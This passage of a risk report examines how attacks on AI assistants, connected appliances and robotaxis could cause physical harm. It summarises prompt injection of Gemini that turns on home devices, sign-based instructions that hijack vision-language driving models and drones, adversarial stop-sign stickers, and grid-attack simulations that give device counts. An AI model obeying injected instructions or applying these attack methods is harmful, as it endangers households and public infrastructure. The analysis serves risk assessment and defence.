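These scores are useful for deciding what to fix first, but "very likely" means that an attack is easy, not that most Gemini users should expect one. The boiler and the lights get the same score because the method assumes a typical user who can switch them off. Like CVSS scores, the scores don't account for how many people one attack reaches.

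The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. In a response printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios theoretical but listed several changes. Gemini now asks for the user's approval before many sensitive actions, including some that control devices. Google also improved its filters for suspicious links and for instructions hidden in outside material, then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. For physical harm, the approval step matters most, because it stops the model from taking some actions on its own. It works less well if people get so many requests that they approve them without reading.

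Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much risk would remain under their own proposed defences, such as a rule that stops the assistant from starting other agents after it has read outside material. They judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. This lowers the average to 1.17 and the window attack's rating from critical to medium.

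One more point on any of the six ratings would change that estimate. It would raise the average to 1.33, above the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and move the window attack up to high. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the published defences they tried by adapting their attacks, which gives some reason to expect that an attacker might be able to raise a rating by that one point.

### The worst case for one household

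Of the serious harms, the Gemini experiments demonstrated spying most directly. A stalker who can start a video call or locate a phone does not need anything else in the house to be connected. For a burglary, the house needs a connected lock or window, and the attacker has to be nearby or work with somebody who is.

Fire is possible but harder to cause. An electric water heater normally has a thermostat and a separate safety cut-out, neither of which an assistant can control. A portable heater plugged into a smart socket is more dangerous, because an attacker could turn it on when somebody may have left laundry on it, believing it was off. Locking people in is less plausible than letting a burglar in, since most smart locks open by hand from the inside.

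The heat or cold in the thermostat example is dangerous mainly to people who cannot correct the setting themselves. The assistant can also harm someone just by talking. In one experiment, it read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. The researchers rated the safety impact as moderate, but it could be much worse for a person already in crisis.

A household robot would remove some of these limits. An assistant can operate only the devices connected to it, but a robot with arms could turn the knob of an old gas cooker or put laundry on the heater. Manufacturers can cap a robot's force and speed with hardware the AI does not control, but a slow, gentle movement is enough to start a fire. Nassi and colleagues cite the expected use of language models in humanoid robots and self-driving cars as a reason to deal with these attacks early.

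In any of these cases the deaths would probably be limited to the people in one building. This would be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, but far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in the American state laws.

### When millions of homes share one assistant

Attacking more homes takes little extra work, because the attacker can send the same invitation to more people. Nassi and colleagues also expect attacks that don't target anyone in particular. For instance, an attacker might put instructions in the name of a restaurant on an online map, and an assistant would read them whenever somebody nearby asked where to eat. Some assistants already process incoming messages automatically, for example to summarise notifications, so the user might not have to ask anything.

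Suppose an attacker uses a shared assistant to switch off the heating in a million homes on a very cold day. At the earlier example's invented rate of one death per 120,000 home-hours without heat, 200 people would die if the heating stayed off for 24 hours. If 95% of households turned it back on within an hour and the rest went without for the full day, about 18 would die. Simple wall controls could therefore prevent most of the deaths. But the remaining 5% would include many of the people too frail or confused to use those controls, so 18 may be too low.

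Homes also share an electricity grid, which creates a danger that no single household can fix. Switching on a million heaters at once would do little harm inside each home, but it could disrupt the power supply for everyone, including people who have never owned an assistant.

### Could hijacked appliances black out a grid?

The research on this question is about connected devices, not AI. Each of the main studies assumes that the attacker already controls many internet-connected heaters, air conditioners or chargers and simulates how the grid would respond, so the simulation doesn't depend on how the attacker got control.

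Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, or 50 in most other places. Power stations with spare capacity then raise their output. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can cause a blackout.

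To raise electricity demand by one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, an attacker would have to switch on about 333,000 heaters of 3 kilowatts each. Heaters that were already running would not count. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, keeps at least 2.7 gigawatts in reserve in case it loses two nuclear units at once, according to *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019). An attacker would need 900,000 idle heaters just to use up that reserve, and grids have further protections after that.

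The argument began a year earlier, when *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) concluded that such attacks could cause large blackouts. It first used a simple model of the western North American grid, with nine connection points (buses) and 315 megawatts of demand. In this model, a sudden 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in less than ten seconds. To cause that rise, an attacker would need to switch on about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 large water heaters.

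Soltan and colleagues' most alarming result came from a simulation using data on the Polish grid. At the summer peak of 2008, a 1% rise in demand, or 210 megawatts, overloaded one line after another until 263 had failed and 86% of demand went unmet. But on the 2004 grid, a 1% rise caused one line failure and no outage, and a 10% rise cut off 46% of demand. The 2008 grid had more lines already carrying heavy loads. The researchers acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the grid's protections and that their cascades might represent the worst case.

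Huang and colleagues included the grid's protections in their model. The most important is **automatic load shedding**, in which relays cut off chosen blocks of customers, avoiding hospitals, to keep the rest of the grid running. Under the settings they used, the grid sheds 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, and the total rises to 15% at 58.9 and 25% at 58.3. Generators disconnect after two seconds below 58.0, so load shedding normally acts first. On the same nine-bus model, a 15% jump in demand caused a total blackout without load shedding, but with it the grid dropped 15% of demand and kept every generator connected.

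They then simulated a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses, which they had agreed not to name. A 1% rise in demand, or 823 megawatts, lowered the frequency only to about 59.9 hertz and triggered no protection. A 10% rise, equal to more than eight million air conditioners, triggered the first stage of load shedding within about three seconds, and the frequency then steadied. A 30% rise, equal to about 24 million air conditioners, split the grid into regions running at different frequencies but did not black it out.

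They also disputed the Polish result. Operators must run a grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any one major component, and a grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand does not seem to meet that rule. Soltan and colleagues' model may have predicted the collapse partly because it removed a line as soon as it was overloaded, whereas a real line can carry extra current for a while before a relay disconnects it.

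One of Huang and colleagues' results is less reassuring than they suggest. They simulated an attacker who raised demand by 10% and then cut it sharply to push the frequency too high. The frequency settled at 61.7 hertz, just below the 61.8 hertz at which generators disconnect immediately. But in the paper's settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so the grid would have had about half a minute to bring the frequency down before losing generators.

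Load shedding also causes harm. Five per cent of demand on that grid is about 4,100 megawatts, enough for two million homes using 2 kilowatts each. People who rely on medical equipment at home could lose power even though the grid's protections had worked.

In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) considered a better-informed attacker. They agreed that switching on devices evenly across a grid rarely works, and in their simulations it caused a blackout at most about 4% of the time. Their attacker instead uses published operating data to find the places where voltage is closest to collapse, and switches on devices only there. Voltage varies across a grid much more than frequency does, so ordinary load shedding, which cuts demand evenly everywhere, may do little for the area that is short of power.

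The team tested this on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 6,097 megawatts of demand. The attacker controlled 150,000 devices of 3 kilowatts each, or 450 megawatts in total. The paper reports a success rate of up to 91%, on a measure that penalizes both failed attacks and missed chances to attack. The simulated blackout came about ten seconds after the attack, though the attacker might first have to wait about three hours for a suitable moment.

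| Study | Grid model | Demand moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Simplified western North America, 9 buses | 30% rise | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland in 2008, 3,120 buses | 1% rise | 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | Real North American grid, over 5,000 buses | 1% rise | No protection needed |
| Huang and colleagues | Same | 10% rise | 5% of demand shed, no blackout |
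| Shekari and colleagues | New England test model, 39 buses | Part of a 450-megawatt total, at weak points | Blackout, with success rates up to 91% |

The New England result needs some caution, because the attacker switches on only a small part of the 450 megawatts. With devices spread evenly over 39 buses, an attack from three of them would add about 35 megawatts, or 0.6% of demand. A single large factory can draw that much. A grid that collapses after such a small change must already be close to its limits. Huang and colleagues made much the same objection to the Polish result. Shekari and colleagues reply that operators often run modern grids near those limits to save money. They also describe their model as larger than the New York and California systems combined, but its demand is well below that of either state.

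The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Cardenas co-wrote both of the later papers, and Huang and Baldick reviewed an early version of *MaDIoT 2.0*. The evidence on evenly spread attacks favours Huang and colleagues, who used the largest and most realistic model and included the protections. It is still unclear whether a targeted attack could black out a grid like the one they modelled, because they assumed that the hijacked devices were spread evenly, and Shekari and colleagues used much smaller models.

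A targeted attack would also be easier to defend against than one might expect from the 91%. Errors of 5% in the published data cut the attacker's performance by about 26%, so publishing less precise figures would help. Shekari and colleagues also redesigned load shedding to cut demand first where voltage was falling fastest, and the model grid then recovered from an attack that would otherwise have blacked it out. They recommended testing the redesign further before anyone relies on it during ordinary faults.

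Hijacked appliances could also prolong a blackout, making it more costly. Engineers restart a grid in small separate sections, which are easier to destabilise than the whole grid. In Soltan and colleagues' nine-bus model, a 10% to 20% jump in demand during the restart could cause it to fail.

### Batteries, solar panels and car chargers

The three grid studies dealt mostly with heaters and air conditioners. Newer household devices can each shift more power. A home battery can switch from supplying 5 kilowatts to drawing 5, which changes the balance between supply and demand by 10 kilowatts. A solar inverter, which converts the panels' current for household use, can stop supplying power instantly. This has the same effect on the grid as switching on a heater.

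| Device and typical size | Number needed for 1 gigawatt | Number needed to match the 2,700-megawatt Texas reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Heater, 3 kW, switched on | 333,000 | 900,000 |
| Solar inverter, 5 kW, switched off at full output | 200,000 | 540,000 |
| Car charger, 7 kW, switched on | 143,000 | 386,000 |
| Battery, 5 kW, switched from supplying to drawing | 100,000 | 270,000 |

These are minimum numbers, because solar panels produce nothing at night, chargers draw power only when a car is plugged in and not fully charged, and few batteries are supplying full power at any moment. But many owners buy from the same manufacturers and leave control to the manufacturer's online service, so a single break-in could reach many devices. Shekari and colleagues cite a projection of 18.7 million electric vehicles on American roads by 2030. If an attacker could start charging 5% of them at 7 kilowatts,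 demand would rise by about 6,500 megawatts, though this would be spread over several separate grids.

Solar power can also make the protections less effective. The heavy spinning parts of conventional generators slow any change in frequency. Solar panels have no such parts, so the frequency can fall faster on a sunny day when fewer conventional generators are running. Load shedding can also make the shortage worse if the relays cut off a neighbourhood whose roofs are sending power to the grid, because this removes supply as well as demand.

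An attacker who can install new software on inverters or batteries might also be able to permanently disable them. The grid could recover within hours while owners waited months for replacements. In a remote area that depends on its own solar panels and batteries, that wait could do more harm than the original power cut.

Some home battery networks already use AI models to forecast prices or sunshine and decide when thousands of batteries should charge. An attacker who corrupted the forecasts could make the control program send harmful commands without breaking into any battery. A fixed limit on how quickly the batteries' combined output can change would contain the damage, whatever the model predicted.

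### What a shared assistant adds

A conventional attacker has to find a flaw in each brand of heater or charger, or in the app that controls it. An assistant already has permission to operate many brands, so one weakness in it could give access to all of them. Soltan and colleagues named home assistants as a possible way into appliances in 2018, before these products had language models that a calendar invitation could mislead.

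Prompt injection is poorly suited to attacking a grid, however, because its timing is hard to control. Suppose ten million homes use the same assistant, each has one idle 3-kilowatt heater, and each receives one malicious message. At the success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, from 0.5% to 8.5%, the attacker would add between 150 and 2,550 megawatts of demand. The upper figure is close to the Texas reserve. But if each heater came on when its owner next spoke to the assistant, and this was spread over perhaps 12 hours, demand would rise by an average of less than 4 megawatts a minute. Operators deal with faster changes every morning, and many of the heaters would reach their set temperature and switch off.

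An ordinary break-in at the company that runs the assistant would be much more dangerous. An intruder could send a command to every home in the same second, without having to mislead the model. The company is probably better defended than a typical maker of smart sockets, but a breach would also have far greater consequences.

Central control also helps defenders. Soltan and colleagues point out that a grid operator can't easily tell which homes contain hijacked devices, and has no way to disconnect them individually. But the company behind an assistant could within minutes stop it from operating any device in any home, and people could use their switches and dials until engineers had fixed the problem. This shutdown would come too late to prevent a blackout that develops in ten seconds, but it could stop the attacker from interfering with the grid's restart.

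A random delay protects the grid from the moment an attack begins. British regulations made in 2021 require new home car chargers to wait for a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they respond to many scheduled or remote changes. A gigawatt of extra demand spread over ten minutes arrives at about 1.7 megawatts a second, which gives power stations time to respond. The delay has to be in the device itself, or an intruder who controls the assistant could turn it off.

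## Could an attack on AI paralyse a city's transport?

Comiter's 2019 paper opens with a terrorist on foot who carries only a roll of tape. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car misread it as a green light. At one quiet junction this causes a crash, but at the largest junctions of a big city, Comiter wrote, it would "bring the transportation system to its knees". The crash is plausible for some cars, but citywide paralysis is much less plausible because the terrorist has to tape every sign by hand. An attacker who could stop a whole fleet of cars through the company that runs them would come much closer to paralysing a city.

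### What tape can do to a car

Comiter's evidence was an experiment reported by Eykholt and colleagues in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and showed pictures of it to a program that recognises American road signs. The program classified the sign as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The program only labelled pictures and had no control over the car.

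A self-driving car sees the sign many times as it approaches. Suppose it stops if it reads the sign correctly in even one of 20 frames. With an 84.8% error rate, it would misread all 20 only about 4% of the time if errors in different frames were independent. They are not independent, because the same stickers are in every frame, so the true figure would be higher.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested previously published attacks on traffic sign recognition against commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did far worse than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker then has to fool the car the whole time the sign is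 in view. Memory may make it easier to add a false sign, because one mistaken reading could be enough.

Robotaxis have further checks. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, constantly compare data from their cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor) with a detailed stored map. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car still has that record when someone puts tape on the sign. Lohn pointed out that the lidar may also detect crossing traffic. A cheaper car that relies on cameras has fewer checks, though it usually has a driver.

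Even if the tape worked, it would affect only the cars that passed that sign. The largest junctions in most cities have traffic lights, so there may be no stop sign to tape. If the terrorist still caused a two-car crash at each of 200 junctions, 400 cars would be blocking the road. The crashes would severely strain the emergency services, but the first few would probably lead police to check the signs.

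### Signs that give orders

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to interpret a scene and decide what to do. Because the model can read, an attacker may be able to give it instructions by writing them on a sign, which is a form of prompt injection.

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used AI to search for wording and colours that would make a model obey a sign, then placed the signs in scenes for several vehicles. The attack worked up to 81.8% of the time in driving tests, up to 95.5% against a drone meant to follow a particular vehicle, and up to 68.1% against a drone choosing a place for an emergency landing. It also worked in more than 87% of real-world trials with a small robotic car.

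These were research systems, and the results do not show that a sign could redirect a commercial robotaxi. The harm depends largely on what the language model controls. If it only describes the scene while separate software avoids collisions, a malicious sign might send the car down the wrong street. If the model directly controls steering or landing, the sign could cause a crash or make a drone land on an occupied roof. As with tape, the harm stays near the sign, except with military drones, where a wrong target could have wider consequences.

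### How many stalled cars would stop Manhattan?

An attacker would need to reach thousands of vehicles at once to paralyse a city. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates what would happen if an attacker suddenly disabled many cars in Manhattan. The cars in the study are connected to the internet but need not have any AI, and the study does not examine how the attacker gains access to them. It still applies to robotaxis, because a stalled car blocks the street whether a person or an AI was driving it.

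The calculation starts with a single two-lane road, where one stalled car leaves room to pass. Two stalled cars in different lanes block the road if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because another car can't weave between them. If both cars stop at random places along a road of length L, the chance that they block it is q(2 − q), where q is 14 metres divided by L. For a one-kilometre road, this is about 2.8%.

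That sounds small, but the number of possible pairs rises quickly. With six stalled cars in each lane there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is about 0.972 to the power of 36, or 36%. The road is therefore blocked with a probability of 64%, which the paper rounds to about 60%. Three cars per lane would block it only 22% of the time, and 12 per lane 98% of the time. The general formula, for ℓ lanes and ρ stalled cars per kilometre of each lane, is:

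probability of a blocked road = 1 − [1 − (q(2 − q))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

The formula matched the team's traffic simulations closely, and also matched results based on recorded positions of real American drivers.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan, blocking each street at random with the probability the formula gives for its length and number of lanes. As more streets close, small areas break off from the network. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the stalled cars form a continuous barrier and the network splits into pieces of similar size, so a driver can no longer cross the city. Physicists call this sudden change **percolation**.

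Almost every junction still has a route to a hospital and a fire station when there are fewer than about ten stalled cars per kilometre of lane, but nearly every street is blocked when there are more than about 20. The critical density is 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, which is roughly 10% of the density of cars packed bumper to bumper on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of the density in moderate traffic.

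According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), stalling 20% of all cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, splitting the city into islands a few blocks wide. At 10%, traffic would still move, but too slowly for emergency vehicles to get through quickly. Vivek and colleagues note that each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. They put the chance of city-wide disruption above 40% if an attacker disabled one maker's cars at rush hour, and above 95% for two makers.

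### What the model assumes

The model assumes that all the hacked cars stop at the same moment, in random places, and that nobody moves them. It describes the first few minutes well enough but does not show how long the paralysis would last.

The study is too optimistic because it leaves out several factors. Traffic from blocked streets would spill into open ones, and passengers would get out and walk among the cars. An attacker could also choose to stall cars on bridges or at the busiest junctions. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a follow-up conference talk, argued that such traffic dynamics could cause serious slowdowns with fewer hacked cars. The researchers also expect cities without Manhattan's regular grid, such as Boston or Atlanta, to be easier to paralyse.

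Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. The formula treats every single-lane street as blocked once any car in the city is hacked, even if no hacked car is on that street. Drivers in the model never mount a pavement, use the opposite lane or push a stalled car aside. The carmaker example also assumes that one intrusion can stop all of a maker's cars, including old ones that may have no internet connection.

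The model is most useful for estimating orders of magnitude. With fewer than about 2,500 hacked cars in Manhattan, more than 95% of street segments stay open. But in one random run, 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

### Wuhan, March 2026

Two accidental stoppages give some idea of what happens when a robotaxi fleet fails. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu began stopping in traffic in Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage of more than 100 cars to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

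Other accounts describe a more serious incident. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean trade press article, reports rear-end collisions and emergency call buttons that failed. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese commentary, also mentions several collisions and describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came. These collisions are consistent with the police report, since a crash need not injure anyone, but somebody could easily have died.

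According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were. This explanation is plausible but not an official finding. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details by July.

If the explanation is right, an attacker might be able to make the cars stop just by cutting their connection to the cloud, for instance with a denial-of-service attack, without taking control of any car or defeating its AI. Having 100 cars stop together on a fast road can be dangerous, even though stopping is sensible for a single car that cannot determine what to do.

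The service took far longer to recover than the streets did. Baidu suspended it across the city the next day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that it returned to some outer districts in early August. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months while regulators reviewed the industry. The four-month suspension probably cost Baidu more than the stoppage did.

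### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

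As a precaution, a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the trouble arose because so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up. Waymo has about 70 such workers on duty at any time for its global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Mobile phone networks also failed, so some cars could not reach anyone.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is more than Waymo had in the city, so the number probably counts stops rather than cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car.

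A few badly placed cars caused most of the recorded harm. SFCTA found that at least three directly hindered emergency services, and one of these delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a robotaxi was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and the chief executive later told the mayor that the reported locations had been clear before 7 p.m. The service resumed the next day. Waymo mentions no injuries in its own account.

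San Francisco is a less clear test than Wuhan because the traffic lights and phone networks failed at the same time as the robotaxis. Waymo blames the failed traffic lights for most of the gridlock, and it is probably right, since ordinary cars far outnumbered robotaxis. But an attacker who wanted to cause chaos might well disable both the traffic lights and the robotaxis.

### Are today's fleets large enough?

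The model's limit of 2,500 stalled cars applies to Manhattan, which covers about 59 square kilometres. Dividing the number of cars by area gives a rough comparison with the two real fleets.

| Case | Stalled cars | Area, sq km | Cars per sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan model, streets still connected | 2,500 | 59 | 42 |
| San Francisco, if every Waymo stopped | 1,000 | 121 | 8 |
| San Francisco, cars retrieved by hand | 63 | 121 | 0.5 |
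| Wuhan, if 1,000 robotaxis stopped | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Wuhan, cars that did stop | 100 | 3,000 | 0.03 |

The area given for Wuhan is the service's full operating zone, as reported by FintecDaily. The Los Angeles Times puts the fleet there in the hundreds, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it at more than 1,000. The table uses the higher figure.

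In the model, Manhattan's streets remain connected at a density of stalled cars that it would take about 5,000 stalled robotaxis to match in San Francisco. GSMinfo gives Waymo's total fleet as just over 4,000, spread over 15 American cities. Stopping all of one robotaxi company's cars at random therefore could not break up a large city's street network today. The same reasoning does not apply to privately owned cars, because a large carmaker may have hundreds of thousands of internet-connected vehicles in one metropolitan area.

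The comparison also shows that percolation can understate harm. The model would count a city with 63 stalled cars as almost unaffected, yet in San Francisco that many delayed an ambulance and a fire crew. Robotaxis also gather where passengers are, so their average density across a city can be very low even when many are stuck in one place. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

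In an invented example, an attack stops transport in a city of a million people. Each day, 40 residents need help within minutes and a quarter of them die because it comes late, which gives ten deaths. The stoppage would have to last more than five days to pass the threshold of 50 deaths in the American state laws. If each resident also lost three hours a day, valued at $20 an hour, the stoppage would cost $60 million a day and reach $1 billion in 17 days.

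A stoppage during another disaster could be far worse. After an earthquake, many more people need rescuing, and fires spread while fire engines are held up. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the San Francisco outage that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. An attacker could wait for an earthquake, or stop the cars during a bombing or a major fire.

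### Cars that move dangerously

A car that stops is usually less dangerous than one that accelerates into a crowd. If an attacker made 1,000 cars speed up in busy streets and 6% of them killed one person each, 60 people would die within minutes, enough to pass the legal threshold even without an ambulance delay or earthquake.

The evidence that an attacker could take control of a fleet is much weaker than the evidence that they could stop it. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet and cut its power on a highway, with a journalist at the wheel. They could also disable its brakes at low speed. They used conventional hacking on one car with no AI driver, but the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because others had the same flaw. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the same control over a robotaxi fleet.

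Accidental faults show that shared software can make many cars drive badly in the same way. Jacobs reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state issued the order in November 2026 after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. An attacker who could install an update might introduce a similar fault deliberately, perhaps one that appears only on a chosen day.

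Making driverless cars hit people would be harder than stopping them. Waymo's remote workers respond to its cars' requests for help, but each car's own software does the driving, so an intruder using a remote worker's computer probably couldn't steer a car into a crowd. The intruder would have to change the driving software and get the altered version past the company's tests and the cars' own checks on updates. A separate emergency braking system could still prevent some collisions, unless the same update disabled it. A capable state might manage all this, and the harm would be severe enough that companies should not rely on the attack being difficult.

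### Traffic lights, trains and emergency calls

AI controls some traffic lights. In Pittsburgh, a system called Surtrac adjusts the timing at some junctions from second to second. An attacker who fed it false traffic counts could cause long queues. Causing crashes would be harder, because American signal cabinets contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting directions get a green light at the same time. Enough flashing junctions would still slow a city's traffic badly, as the unlit ones did in San Francisco.

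Railways keep a similar separation. Software may plan timetables or drive a metro train, but an independent signalling system, called an interlocking, prevents two trains from entering the same section of track. An attack on the AI would therefore be more likely to stop trains than to make them collide. Stopping them may not require an attack on AI. In August 2023, people in Poland used radio signals to trigger the emergency stop on about 20 trains.

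Emergency dispatch has no comparable physical safeguard. If AI sorts calls by urgency, an attacker who corrupted it could move a call about a heart attack to the back of the queue, and the caller would have no way of knowing. The danger depends on whether a human dispatcher also hears each call. Dispatchers have less time to check the AI's sorting when traffic is also disrupted. During the San Francisco outage, emergency calls rose by 40%, according to GSMinfo, and dispatchers spent nearly three hours on the phone with Waymo.

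### Keeping one attack from stopping every car

Vivek and colleagues recommend dividing connected cars among separate networks. If Manhattan had 20 networks, each serving 5% of its connected cars, hacking any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of splitting its streets into disconnected parts. Georgia Tech's account describes a version in which neighbouring cars can't be hacked at the same time. This would prevent many of the blockages, because two stalled cars block a two-lane road only if they are close together.

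Twenty separate networks could still fail together if they all accept updates from the same server or run software with the same flaw. Separation also costs money and makes it harder for a company to repair its whole fleet quickly. A cheaper partial measure is to send each update to a few cars first and wait before updating the rest, but this fails against hidden behaviour set to appear later.

Remote assistance works well for isolated problems but badly when many cars need help at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, says a robotaxi blockage takes about 20 minutes to clear on average, according to GSMinfo. If all 1,000 of Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed help and each occupied one of the company's 70 remote workers for that long, the last would wait nearly five hours. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in the blackout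 were blocking others, so workers who handle each car separately may not know which to move first. Cummings wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

More remote workers would not help if the attacker had cut the connection, so the car has to be able to leave the traffic lane and park on its own. CBS News quotes Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, who said that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a phone signal and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection or failed remote help, according to the commentary on Wuhan.

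Companies can also take cars off the road before trouble starts if they have warning, as they do when a storm is forecast, but an attacker would give none. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco in November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Two of its cars still got stuck on flooded streets.

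After a sudden stoppage, people have to move the cars. If 50 tow trucks each cleared one car an hour, 2,500 cars would take 50 hours, and longer if the trucks had to get through the same blocked streets. Driving the cars away by hand is much faster, and a police officer who can take the wheel may clear a lane in a minute or two. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. Some newer designs cannot be driven by hand, such as the robotaxi from Amazon's company Zoox, which has no steering wheel.

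## Could an attack on AI cut off power, water or medical care?

AI drives a robotaxi, but in power grids, waterworks and hospitals it more often forecasts demand, watches for faults or advises staff, while people or simpler machines carry out the work. An attacker who fools the AI may therefore mislead an operator without controlling any equipment. The danger depends on how readily the operator acts on the false information, and on the few places where AI already controls equipment.

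### Where these services use AI

Engineers often divide an industrial plant into levels, a scheme called the Purdue model. Level 0 is the sensors, motors and valves, and level 1 is the local controllers that run them. Operators supervise one process from level 2 and a whole site from level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's office networks.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published with agencies from seven countries in December 2025 (nine agencies in all), uses these levels to describe where AI is found. Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive machine learning, such as a model that detects early signs of a fault or estimates when a generator will need repair. Language models are mostly used in the offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of these systems only advise people. The main exception is at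 level 1, where some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, and a wrong output could affect equipment before anyone has read it.

Electricity companies have been cautious about using AI. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, cites surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. Many trials may never lead to regular use. *Cognito Workbook 2026*, a guide for grid operators (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), cites data from across the economy in which only 5% of AI pilot projects delivered lasting value. Even a pilot that delivers no lasting value can give an attacker a way in if the company connects it to live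 equipment and then forgets about it.

Two newer uses bring AI closer to controlling the grid. One is estimating how much power a transmission line can safely carry in the current weather, since a line can carry more when wind cools it. The other is running virtual power plants, which are networks of home batteries, car chargers, thermostats and solar panels that software manages as if each network were one power station. CSIS cites a US government projection that virtual power plants could meet 10% to 20% of peak demand by 2030.

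Waterworks can use AI to schedule pumps, look for leaks and suggest chemical doses. Hospitals can use it to flag urgent scans, warn of infections and write up consultations. A doctor or nurse normally decides what to do next, though some devices, such as automated insulin pumps, adjust treatment themselves.

### What a corrupted forecast can do

A grid operator uses a forecast of demand to decide a day ahead which power stations should be ready to run. Weather is one of the main inputs to the forecast, because people use more electricity when it is very hot or cold. Chen, Tan and Zhang, in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), showed in simulation that an attacker could push such a forecast up or down without knowing how the forecasting model worked, by altering the temperatures it received from an online weather service. The false forecasts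 raised the simulated grid's costs and sometimes forced it to cut customers off.

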